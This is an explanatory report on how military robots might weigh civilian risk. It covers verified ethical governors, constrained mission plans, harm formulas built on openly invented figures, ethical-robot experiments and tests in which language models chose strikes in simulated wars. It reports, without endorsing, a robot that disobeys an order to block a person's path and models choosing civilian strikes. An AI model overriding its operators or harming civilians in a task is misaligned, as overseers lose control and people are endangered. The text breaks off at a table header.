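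The program would therefore withdraw the robot. It would rank staying beside the flats second and moving to the other site last. In the invented figures used earlier, the residents' monthly risk of death was 0.5% without the robot, 0.4% with it beside the flats and 0.35% with it at the other site, so the program would rank the options from most to least dangerous for the residents. A model checker would still confirm that the program had followed its policy.

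Swapping the two ranks makes the program stay. Moving, the compromise, comes last in both orders because it breaks two rules slightly instead of one rule badly. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. A planner could label a plan a violation only if the harm passed some threshold, and then moving might violate nothing. But the choice would depend on the threshold, which the proof doesn't cover. To account for the size of each harm, the designer has to give it a number.

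*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a related design that comes closer to handling the danger a robot's presence creates. Its governor contains a "consequence engine", which predicts the likely outcomes of the robot's options before the governor selects one. Such an engine could treat staying as an option and predict what would follow from it. The verification covers how the governor decides once it has the predictions. For a robot beside the flats, the engine would have to predict what an enemy gunner is about to do, which is much harder than predicting where a robot will be in ten seconds.

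Perception is another obstacle. A system that detects people in windows will probably have learned to do so from examples, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that learning procedures are likely to limit formal verification. It also considers it unrealistic to verify a complete, complex system fully by formal methods, so a proof can provide only some of the evidence that a robot is safe to use. A proof that the robot always leaves when it believes the flats are occupied would not help residents its cameras had missed.

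### Mission plans that a commander can test

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, propose putting moral reasoning in a robot's orders instead of in the robot. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, they argue that people can supervise a robot ethically without constant contact. The operator adds constraints to the mission orders, such as no-fly zones, time limits and permissions that the robot needs before it acts.

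The orders form a flow diagram of goals. They specify what the robot does next if a goal succeeds, fails, or ends because the robot is about to break a constraint. The group's standard example is an underwater vehicle that searches one area, takes a sample, searches another area, meets a second vehicle and returns. One of its constraints is to stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.

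A plan for the observation robot could have three goals: watch from beside the flats, watch from the second site, and withdraw. If the link is down and a drone has been overhead for two minutes, the robot warns the residents and moves to the second site. If its watch at the flats ends in any other way, it withdraws directly. At the second site, it watches until its time is up or something goes wrong, then withdraws. This plan allows 15 possible sequences of outcomes, and a commander could go through all of them on one sheet of paper.

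The group tests plans in much the same way. A person plays the vehicle and enters success, failure or constraint at each step, while the program gives the next goal. This can cover every case only if the plan is small and has no loops. The robot beside the flats therefore couldn't go back and forth between the two sites as drones came and went. If the commander wanted it to return after the danger passed, he would have to write the return into the plan as a separate goal.

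The flow diagram avoids the clash between the two presence rules because a person has already decided which duty takes priority at each step. The group distrusts robots that derive their actions from general rules at the highest level of control, because a hidden contradiction in the rules can make them behave unpredictably. If a commander forgets to specify what happens after a constraint, the gap is visible in a flow diagram.

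The group also uses a Mission Execution Ontology, which formally defines goals, constraints and vehicles and how they may be related. Software uses it to look for loops, for goals that the robot can never reach, and for tasks that the chosen vehicle can't perform. A vehicle qualifies for a mission only if it can recognise every constraint in it. If the observation robot can't tell when a drone is overhead, the software should reject the plan before the robot leaves its base. That would benefit the residents, but the software relies on someone's statement that the robot can recognise a drone and can't test the camera.

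The group tested its control software on two small uncrewed submarines, Phoenix and Aries, in Monterey Bay, and showed that it could carry out a planned mission. But Phoenix's plans had no branches for failure, and those for Aries branched only on success or failure. The researchers hadn't yet thought of the separate branch for constraints, which is the part of the design that would protect the residents. They later ran that branch in simulation, so it had less practical testing than the rest.

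Exhaustive testing also covers only the top-level plan, which contains goals such as "go to the second site". The software that finds a way round rubble and parked cars has to handle too many possible situations to test them all. The group therefore set a time limit, after which the goal counts as failed and the plan moves on to the next one. This prevents the robot from searching for a route for ever, but when the time runs out it may be between the two sites, beside a different building.

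According to Brutzman and colleagues, the result "constraint" can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the robot can't tell whether it has succeeded. The residents need the robot to distinguish these cases. If it leaves because shelling is likely, it should sound the alarm first, but if it leaves because time has run out, an alarm would send 40 people to the cellar needlessly.

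The researchers believe that such plans make it possible to hold a single human legally responsible for the mission. The diagram clearly shows what its author approved, so the author can fairly be held responsible for sending the robot to the wrong place after a drone appears. But if the robot never detected the drone, the people who vouched for its sensors bear more of the responsibility.

### Legal clauses that software enforces

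The most recent of these proposals, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), starts from the law and sets out an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The paper is mainly about software agents that act for businesses and governments, and the difficulty of establishing who is legally responsible for what these agents do. But its definition of an AI agent includes drones, robots and autonomous weapons, and its discussion of defence covers an accountable officer, the chain of command and the mission plan.

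Under AULA, a register entry ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Cryptography binds the system to "smart legal instruments", legal documents with clauses that software can evaluate while the system operates. A clause can also bring in the legislation, regulations and court decisions that apply to a particular act, as they stand at the time. The responsible person can revoke the system's authority, a power that Blycha and colleagues describe as a legal kill switch.

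For defence, they would treat the mission plan itself as a smart legal instrument. ROE would fit naturally into such a plan. For example, the officer responsible for the observation robot might approve a clause forbidding it to stay within 150 metres of an inhabited building after a drone has found the robot. Software would evaluate the clause whenever the robot chose to stay or move, and record the result, so investigators could later see which clause applied and who had authorised it.

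The architecture distinguishes deterministic clauses from clauses that need semantic evaluation. A minimum distance can be a deterministic clause, because the same measurements always give the same answer. "Take constant care to spare the civilian population" needs semantic evaluation, because someone or something has to interpret it. If a language model interpreted it, the clause would be legally binding on the owner, but the robot's behaviour would depend on a judgment that nobody had checked in advance. Writing the rules as clauses would also not resolve the conflict between warning the residents and not drawing fire onto them, since clauses can conflict just as rules can.

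So far AULA is only a design. Blycha and colleagues list its formal specification, a model of the threats against it and its empirical validation as open questions, and they include defence use and the drafting of clauses among its limits. So they have not proved that the clauses would constrain a robot as intended, which Dennis and colleagues did for a small program, nor have they run a plan on a real vehicle, as the Naval Postgraduate School group did. The argument for AULA is that armies and companies will need some reliable way to link a machine's acts to a responsible person. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether AULA would work.

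Military use would also raise problems that a company doesn't face. States classify their ROE, so they would have to decide what an independent register could hold about a robot without revealing when it may shoot or when it will leave. A robot with no radio link also can't receive a revocation or a new version of a clause. If residents asked the army at noon to remove such a robot from beside their flats, it would still be enforcing the clauses its officer signed that morning.

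## How can the risk from the robot's presence be put into a formula?

The program with ranked concerns put the 300-metre move last because it did not account for the size of each harm. The usual way to quantify a harm is to calculate its expected value. The designer lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the number of deaths in each outcome by that outcome's probability, and adds the results.

### Expected deaths in the next hour

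For each option:

total expected deaths = presence deaths + other deaths

Presence deaths come from attacks the enemy makes because the robot is there. Other deaths come mostly from shelling the district would have suffered anyway. The robot's warnings reduce these deaths, because people who reach the cellar in time survive. We assume the robot holds its fire, so its gun causes no deaths.

Suppose the drone has just found the robot and the software must choose what to do for the next hour. All the figures in this table, and the results calculated from them, are invented.

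| Option | Presence deaths | Other deaths | Total | Chance of mission success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| Move 300 metres | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

If the robot stays, the enemy has a 30% chance of shelling it within the hour, and an attack would kill two residents on average, which gives 0.60 expected deaths. If it moves, the enemy has to find it again, so the chance falls to 20%. Fewer people live near the new site, so an attack there would kill 0.2 people on average. These risks are far higher than the monthly ones used earlier because the enemy now knows where the robot is.

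Other deaths rise from 0.10 to 0.30 as the warnings get worse and then stop. The zero for withdrawing is optimistic because the enemy might still shell the empty spot.

A formula that counts only deaths leaves out injuries, fear and ruined homes. A designer could count a serious injury as some fraction of a death, but would then have to justify that fraction.

### Harm compared with what?

Calling a death a presence death implies that it would not have happened under some alternative course of events, called the baseline. In the table, the baseline for each option is having no robot there.

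Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action. If a person's well-being is U after the action and would have been U₀ after the default action in the same circumstances, then:

harm = max(0, U₀ − U)

Expected harm is the average loss over everything that might happen. The formula counts only losses, so saving one person does not cancel out killing another. The software can treat the rescue as a separate benefit and give it a different weight from the harm.

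They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 20% of patients die, but Treatment 2 kills some who would have recovered without it. If the default is no treatment, the expected harm is zero for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

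For the observation robot, any of the three options could serve as the default. The next table shows the expected harm of each option under each default. It assumes that a weaker warning can only add deaths, and it ignores the small chance that someone would have died of a different cause either way.

| Option | Harm if the default is no robot | Harm if the default is staying | Harm if the default is moving |
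|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Move 300 metres | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the middle column, where staying is the default, a robot that stays harms nobody by definition, even while it draws shells onto the flats. Moving has a harm of 0.09, made up of 0.04 from fire at the new site and 0.05 from the weaker warning. This should worry a designer, because a parked robot seems to be doing nothing, and a programmer could easily choose this baseline without noticing.

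Richens and colleagues suggest that software should maximise expected well-being minus an extra penalty for harm, equal to λ (lambda) times the expected harm. The number λ represents how much worse it is to cause a loss than to let one happen. In a model of drug doses, they found that a slightly lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%.

Such a penalty can backfire when the robot is beside the flats. If λ is 10, one of the values tried for the drug, and the mission is left out, the robot withdraws when the default is no robot and stays when the default is staying. Moving would lead to the fewest deaths, but the robot doesn't choose it in either case. In the drug model, harm could be reduced with almost no loss, whereas here the robot can avoid causing any deaths only by allowing more deaths to happen.

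### A default level of well-being

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to measuring harm against a default action, because whoever performs the default action could then never do harm. If the default is to treat nobody, a hospital that turns every patient away would count as harming no one.

One definition of harm uses a default utility, a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the person ends up below that level and if choosing this action over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

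Beckers and colleagues test for causation by holding certain facts fixed when they consider what would have happened without the action. In one of their examples, an armed drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that might belong to rebels or to refugees. The rebels are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The refugees would have died anyway, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the bomb shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues, however, hold fixed the fact that the rebels' attack did not kill the refugees. Without the bomb, the refugees would then have lived, so the bomb harmed them.

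The same reasoning applies if a shell aimed at the robot kills a resident at 14:10 and an unrelated shell would have hit her kitchen at 14:15. An investigator who only compared outcomes would clear the robot's owners. (Richens and colleagues have a more general formula that traces particular causal paths and can handle such cases. Beckers and colleagues reply that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the paths.)

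*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) turns this definition into a measure. By this measure, Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die on it and four-fifths of those would have survived on Treatment 2, while Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills.

If survival is each resident's default, their measure gives an expected harm in the flats of 0.60 for staying, 0.09 for moving and 0.20 for withdrawing. The other 0.10 deaths would happen under every option, so no option causes them. Moving is now the least harmful option, because the measure also counts the deaths that a robot causes by ending its warnings.

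Whether the robot should count the loss of its warnings as a harm depends on what the residents can expect. Beckers and colleagues compare waiters in the United States, who can expect a tip, with waiters in European countries where tips are unusual. A customer who leaves nothing harms the American waiter but only fails to benefit the European one. Similarly, a robot that withdraws after the residents have come to rely on it harms them. If it was only passing through and nobody knew about its warnings, it arguably just stops benefiting them.

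Richens and colleagues reply that this definition can attribute harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues concede the general difficulty but expect the models people need in practice to be small. A model of a robot with three options is certainly small enough. A more serious danger is that the designer leaves an option out. If the software compared only staying and withdrawing, it would never count the deaths that moving could have prevented.

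Changing the baseline adds or subtracts the same number of expected deaths for every option, so it doesn't affect which option has the lowest total. The software needs a baseline only if it limits deaths caused by the robot's presence or gives them extra weight. In that case the sensible baseline is "no robot", because the residents would complain that the robot drew the shelling.

### Four ways to choose

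**A weighted sum** converts the mission into the same units as the deaths. If V is the number of deaths that full mission success is worth, the robot picks the option with the highest value of:

V × chance of success − total expected deaths

Staying raises the chance of success by 0.2 compared with moving and adds 0.51 deaths. The robot should therefore stay only if V is more than 0.51 / 0.2, which is 2.55. Moving always beats withdrawing, because it is better for both the mission and the residents.

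V may include only the mission's benefits to people other than the residents, since the table already includes the lives that the warnings save in the flats. If the post's only other purpose is to protect nearby soldiers, a V of 2.55 means that success would prevent 2.55 soldiers' deaths in the next hour. A commander who wants the robot to stay should be able to explain where those deaths would occur. The ethical governor's table of military necessity makes a similar trade-off in coarse steps, but nobody has to give such an explanation to use it.

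The weakness of a weighted sum is that a large enough V can outweigh any risk from the robot's presence. The robot will stay if a programmer sets V to 10 because someone has called the mission essential.

**A cap** prevents this by setting a hard limit on the harm the robot's presence may cause. If the cap is 0.05 deaths an hour from the robot's presence, staying is forbidden whatever the mission is worth. Moving and withdrawing both meet the cap, so the software needs a second rule to choose between them. It also needs an instruction for when no option meets the cap, or it may leave the robot where it is.

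Under the **least total harm** rule, the robot moves, because moving leads to the fewest expected deaths (0.19). The rule doesn't take the mission into account. This makes no difference here, but if withdrawing led to 0.18 expected deaths instead of 0.30, the robot would abandon its post to prevent 0.01 expected deaths.

Under **least presence harm**, the robot withdraws, which leads to 0.11 more expected deaths among residents than moving. It sounds like the most cautious rule, and an army worried about blame might prefer it because nobody could say that the robot had attracted the shell.

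It is reasonable to apply the cap first and then use a weighted sum to compare the options that pass. In the running case, the result is to move, whatever the value of V.

### Small risks that add up

At the second site, the robot adds 0.04 expected deaths an hour and is within the cap every time it checks. After 25 hours, it has added 1.0 expected deaths. If each attack killed one person and the hours were independent, the chance of at least one such death would be about 64%.

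An hourly cap therefore needs a budget for the whole mission as well. With a budget of 0.20 presence deaths, the robot could spend five hours at the second site. The budget should apply to the site rather than to each robot. Otherwise an army could swap in an identical robot every five hours and restart the count, even though the same people still lived next to it.

Withdrawing the robot when the budget runs out would make the residents less safe, because expected deaths would rise from 0.19 to 0.30 an hour. It would be better to treat the budget as a deadline for the army to install a siren or help people leave. But if the people exposed to the fire don't benefit from the warnings, the robot should withdraw when the budget runs out.

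People are bad at noticing small risks that add up. Beckers and colleagues discuss formulas that apply a weighting function to each probability, because people sometimes treat tiny probabilities as zero and sometimes exaggerate them. They use this to explain why most drivers don't slow down to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. Such weighting may describe people well, but it would be a poor design for the robot. An expected 0.04 deaths, spread evenly over 40 people, is a one-in-a-thousand risk for each person. If the software rounded that to zero every hour, it would ignore the risk as it added up.

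### When the probabilities are guesses

Without data on harm caused by the robot's presence, a staff officer would have to estimate the 30% and the 20%. Before arguing about the estimates, it helps to calculate how wrong they would have to be to change the decision.

Moving leads to fewer total deaths than staying unless presence deaths beside the flats fall below 0.09. At two deaths per attack, that means a chance of shelling below 4.5%. With an enemy drone overhead, few officers would be confident that the chance was so low. Moving is also better than withdrawing unless presence deaths at the second site exceed 0.15, which would require a 75% chance of an attack there. Moving is therefore a fairly reliable choice even though the estimates are uncertain.

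The cap is more sensitive. Suppose the chance of an attack at the second site is between 2% and 50%. At 50%, presence deaths there would be 0.10, twice the cap. A robot that applied the cap to this most pessimistic estimate would withdraw and leave the residents facing 0.30 expected deaths, although moving would lead to only 0.25 even on that estimate. Being pessimistic only about presence deaths therefore makes the residents worse off.

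A better method is to apply the pessimism to the total. *Quantifying Harm* lists several rules for decisions under uncertainty, one of which considers a range of probabilities and picks the option with the best worst-case expectation. If the chance of shelling beside the flats could be as high as 60%, the worst case is 1.30 expected deaths for staying, 0.25 for moving and 0.30 for withdrawing. The robot moves. (A full calculation would also vary the other deaths, which are just as uncertain.)

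The uncertainties are also correlated. An enemy with plenty of shells is more likely to fire at either site, and more likely to shell the district whether or not the robot is there. Software that treats these uncertainties as independent may compare the risk at one site when the enemy has few shells with the risk at the other when it has many.

### Who bears the risk?

The total number of expected deaths doesn't show how the risk is divided among people. Suppose the whole 0.04 at the second site falls on two people in a farmhouse. Each of them then faces a 2% chance of death in the next hour because of the robot. If the robot stays beside the flats, each of the 40 residents faces a 1.5% chance. Moving the robot still reduces expected deaths from 0.6 to 0.04, but it puts each person in the farmhouse at greater risk than any resident of the flats would face if it stayed.

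Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the total if a group's average harm exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. They suggest that the designer, who has to list the groups in advance, could include any very small group. The farmhouse couple's risk is about 20 times the average across all 42 people, so it would probably trigger the penalty.

If the penalty is very large, the software will spare such groups however much that endangers everyone else. Here it would withdraw the robot, which would raise expected deaths by 0.11. A moderate penalty might do more good by moving the robot to a third site a little farther from the farmhouse, if one is available. A limit on the hourly risk to any single person would have a similar effect and would be easier for a commander to check.

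### Double effect as a program

None of these formulas takes account of intentions, as the doctrine of double effect does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into conditions that a computer can check, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research:

1. The action isn't forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a threshold, γ (gamma).
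3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They also describe a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all because the action is unavoidable. They left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about alternatives.

The program expresses the situation in a logic with operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. To test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one, it removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means.

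They tried the program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. Each death counted as −1 and γ was 0.5. In one version, the agent could switch the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. The program approved, because the switch would have saved the two even if that person had not been there. In the other, the agent could stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. The program rejected the push, because nothing would have stopped the trolley without that person.

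The means test is useful for presence because it can detect the use of residents as human shields. Suppose the software's model predicts that the enemy will hold fire because of the residents. If the test removes the residents from the model, the robot loses its protection, so their exposure was a means. The program would reject the position however valuable the mission was. None of the four rules above would detect this, and they might even favour such a position, since an enemy's reluctance to fire lowers the expected deaths.

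The test can give wrong results when the same people appear in both effects. If a programmer represents the residents as one group, removing the group also removes the good effect of warning it later, so the program may wrongly class the residents' deaths as a means to the warnings. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the test is imperfect and gives less intuitive results when the two effects share an object.

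For the choice beside the flats, the missing fifth condition matters most. Let V be 2, and let the second condition use expected values, with no robot as the comparison. Staying gains 1.8 from the mission and saves 0.20 lives through warnings but causes 0.60 deaths, for a net value of 1.40. This is well above 0.5, and the deaths are neither intended nor a means, so the program allows the robot to stay. But moving has a net value of 1.51 and would prevent most of the presence deaths, so the fifth condition would rule out staying as avoidable. Without that condition, the program checks only whether an option is acceptable, not whether a better one exists. Walzer's double intention addresses the same gap for soldiers.

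The program also can't use expected values here. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say it has no way to handle uncertainty, so it would need definite information about whether the shell will come. *Strength Factors* (2017) later proposed an uncertainty system for the same family of logics.

Finally, the program needs access to the robot's intentions. This is easy if a planner stores an explicit goal such as "warn the soldiers", but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible for a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs. In the case of the flats, though, the commander's intention matters most. A robot whose stored goal is to watch the approaches would pass the test even if the officer who chose the spot was counting on the residents' presence to deter the enemy.

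### Where weights and caps come from

No calculation produces the cap of 0.05 or the value of V. Somebody has to choose them.

Armies have already set comparable numbers for air strikes. In American targeting, a non-combatant casualty value has been the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a more senior commander. It isn't a test of whether the strike is lawful. A similar value could be set for the presence of a robot with a working communications link. If the expected civilian deaths from its presence rose above 0.05 an hour, the decision on whether it should stay would pass from the platoon to, say, the brigade.

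Another approach ties the cap to the danger residents already face. Without the robot, there would be 0.30 expected deaths an hour in the flats, so a cap of 0.05 allows the robot to add about a sixth to that risk. A cap set as a fraction of existing danger gives the least protection to people in the most dangerous places, even when the fraction seems moderate.

Reed and colleagues (2016) based the numbers in their Relative Ethical Violation model partly on a survey of experts and non-experts. The model compares military courses of action by how far each one violates relevant ethical principles. It covers only the ethical part of a commander's decision, not military effectiveness or logistics, so it can't supply V. Before borrowing its weights for the observation robot, a designer would have to check that the respondents had considered cases in which the enemy fires the shot.

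Surveys are a good source only if the respondents roughly agree. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested this for the proportionality rule, which calls for a similar trade-off. They ran experiments with legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries and members of the public. The experiments tested whether the experts' answers converged, whether answers changed when relevant facts changed, and whether people resisted bias. Experts and officers, unlike the public, responded well to relevant facts.

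However, the experts did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilians an attack on a lawful target may kill as a side effect. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that this wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. That might help an army choose which officers should set a robot's limits, but the officers would still have to enter a number.

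Experts can respond sensibly to the facts and still disagree. Two experts may both accept more civilian deaths for a more important target, while one consistently accepts many more than the other. If V came from a single expert, the robot would behave consistently, but its behaviour would depend heavily on which expert the army asked. Averaging several experts' answers would hide their disagreement without resolving it.

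The disagreement matters less if the software reports the value of V at which the decision changes. One expert might put V at 0.2 and another at 2, and both would want the robot to move. Only someone who valued the mission at more than 2.55 deaths would want it to stay. The commander then has to decide only whether the post is worth more than that, without settling on an exact value.

### What current route planners count

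Planners for military ground robots already use most of this mathematics, but they use it to protect the vehicle. In *ARGUS*, Soares and Grilo (2025) describe a planner they developed at Portuguese institutions. They demonstrated it during a Portuguese Army exercise, where they loaded one of its routes into a surveillance robot's control software.

ARGUS divides the terrain into a grid. For each cell, it multiplies the probability that an enemy sensor detects the vehicle there by the consequences of detection, and treats the result as the chance of losing the vehicle in that cell. The consequences can reflect how deadly the threat is or how sensitive the mission is, but the model has no term for civilians. It uses its land-cover map to estimate how fast the vehicle can drive.

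The planner has three modes, which resemble the rules for the flats. The first minimises a weighted sum of travel time and risk. The second finds the fastest route on which no cell's risk exceeds a set limit. The third finds the safest route within a time limit.

Soares and Grilo's simulations show that a cap on the risk of each step can fail badly. With a cap of 0.50 per cell, the planner found a 6.6-kilometre route that took 24 minutes and gave the vehicle a 0.04% chance of surviving. Every cell met the cap, but the risks accumulated, as they would for people living near a robot that stayed within an hourly cap for days. When Soares and Grilo had the planner minimise total risk within 40 minutes, the chance of survival rose to about 12%. The safest route took more than two hours and gave the vehicle a 36% chance.

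ARGUS could account for civilians with the kind of algorithm it already uses. Its third mode minimises one running total while keeping another within a limit, so a commander could replace the time budget with a budget for expected presence deaths along the route. That mode's algorithm found the best route in 25 of 26 test cases and came extremely close in the other. But ARGUS lacks a map of where people are living today and an estimate of what the enemy would fire if it saw the robot there, both of which are much harder to obtain than a better algorithm.

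Until planners have such a map, improving the planners could increase the danger to civilians. Soares and Grilo want a future version to account for objects that block the enemy's view. A planner that minimises detection and accounts for walls that hide the vehicle could send it close to buildings, whether or not anyone lived in them.

Planners for teams of vehicles can create a similar problem with decoys. Sharma, Sinha and Weintraub (2026), in *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)*, simulate uncrewed vehicles crossing airspace that two enemy interceptors patrol. A main vehicle has a weight of 2, an escort 1 and a decoy 0.5, and the less valuable vehicles draw the interceptors away. By their formula, the chance that at least one vehicle gets through rises from 72% with one vehicle to 97.8% with three. In one run, the interceptors caught the escort, and the main vehicle's peak risk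 was lower than when it flew alone.

Sharma and colleagues score each team on its exposure to enemy weapons, how often and how far it exceeds a risk limit, its safety margin and its chance of success. Nobody lives under the simulated airspace, so none of these scores would change if the decoy's route crossed a town.

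## Do such rules hold up in tests and against an enemy who knows them?

Most of the software described so far has run only in simulation. A few groups have put ethical rules into physical robots, and in the best-known experiment the robot had to choose where to position itself.

### A robot that kept others out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, used small wheeled e-puck robots in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Robot A had to reach a goal while avoiding a square "hole" that existed only in software. A second robot, standing in for a human, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. This robot did steer away from obstacles, so robot A could save it by getting in its way.

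Every half second, a simulator tried out about 30 places robot A could go next and predicted ten seconds of movement for both robots. The software then scored the danger to each robot. In the researchers' simplified example, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole.

| Robot A's action | Danger to robot A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
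| Turn right, towards the human | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever robot A does, the rule selects an action safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the human, so here robot A turns right and risks a collision. The rule scores standing still like any other action, whereas the ethical governor falls back on doing nothing.

On its own, robot A avoided the hole in every run. When a second robot stood in for a human, robot A left its course, intercepted that robot and went on to its goal, also in every run. The researchers then added another stand-in, as far from the hole as the first. In 33 runs with two stand-ins, robot A saved one of them in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014), also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

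In each of the 14 failures, robot A had time to save one stand-in. In the videos, it set off towards one, turned towards the other and ran out of time, which Winfield calls dithering. Because the software chose again every half second, a small change in the robots' positions could reverse its choice. Many of the successes were partly luck. The robots never started from exactly the same places at exactly the same moment, so the software sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first, and robot A went to that one.

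The team deliberately gave robot A no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and they wanted a balanced dilemma. But robot A could have done better by picking either one and keeping to its choice. A reader of the blog pointed out that the robots in Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* break ties at random and then stick to the result. With that rule, robot A would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failures.

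The observation robot could switch back and forth between sites in the same way. If it set off for the second site whenever a drone appeared and turned back whenever the drone left, it might spend an hour on the road, where it would be easy to see and poorly placed to warn anyone.

The experiment is good evidence that a simple robot can choose its position for someone else's sake in real time. It provides little evidence about perception, because overhead cameras tracked the robots, a laptop ran the simulations and the programmers told robot A where the hole was. Unlike the hole, an enemy gunner would move and react to robot A.

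### What later versions changed

In 2015 Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the software so that a model checker could examine it. Their version first keeps the actions best for the humans, then considers what is best for the robot. They tested it on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two simulated humans, each with a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole every turn. They proved that a human never fell in if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the second human. The robot also never had to choose between two people it could reach, because of the starting layout, so the proof did not cover the situation in which the 2014 robot dithered.

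Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, applied the idea to humanoid robots and put the rules in a separate layer of software. About once a second, this layer compares up to five destinations. It overrides the robot's plan only if the best and worst differ by more than a set amount. In four experiments with one stand-in human, the robot avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself, went there when ordered to, blocked the stand-in's path to danger, and disobeyed an order so that it could block that path.

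Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, added a planner that proposes protective actions and a recorder that logs every decision for later investigation. They also introduced thresholds, so the software treats two options as equally safe if both keep the human well away from danger. This makes the choice less sensitive to small changes in the sensor readings. The thresholds would help less when both options leave someone in danger, because the software still compares their exact scores and a small change could still reverse the choice. Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws of robotics as their example of an ethical code, and they acknowledge that these laws don't determine whom to save when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

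Their experiments also used a single stand-in human. Winfield captioned a later video of the dilemma "our indecisive robot can save them both" in *Could we make a moral machine*, but one video does not give a success rate. None of this work has left the laboratory. In July 2025, Winfield wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that there were no ethical robots in the real world and probably would not be any for some years.

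### Scoring difficulty and readiness

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) that is trying to measure how well military machines handle ethical choices. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme aims to quantify how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a given system is to act in it. Contractors have to build software that generates military scenarios ranging from easy to hard. Testers could then run a system through the whole range to find where it starts to fail. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, likens the result to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s that is still widely used.

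DARPA has not published a worked example, but one for the observation robot could use three increasingly hard scenarios. In the first, the robot stands beside an empty warehouse with a clear road out. In the second, the flats and their 40 residents replace the warehouse. In the third, a ridge also blocks the view from the second site, and several residents can't manage the stairs. A robot might be ready for the second scenario but not the third.

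In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, most of them with companies such as Lockheed Martin and Saab. The University of New South Wales holds one and is working on it with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the effort "wildly aspirational" and said the team did not know whether it was possible. The programme lasts 24 months, according to Keller, so it should be nearly finished if it is on schedule. DARPA says the work will be public, but its own descriptions of the programme include no scores or finished scale.

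Experts' disagreement about acceptable civilian deaths will probably make readiness harder to score than difficulty. Two officers can agree that a case is hard even if they would decide it differently, but to score a system's readiness, someone has to say which of its answers were right. DARPA also makes following the commander's intent a key part of the programme. That is sensible in general, but a robot could follow that intent perfectly and still endanger residents if it doesn't take their safety into account.

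### Language models choosing targets

Armed forces are also exploring language models as planning aids. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six nations in a 14-turn air war. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

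Half of the 30 actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, such as power plants, that serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three similar real attacks. A strike on a supply bridge counted as 5 deaths, one on a refugee camp as 86 and one on a residential city as 221. Two of his measures count the civilian and the dual-use strikes in each simulation. The other two are the average expected deaths over all these strikes and the expected deaths from the worst strike in each simulation.

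| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
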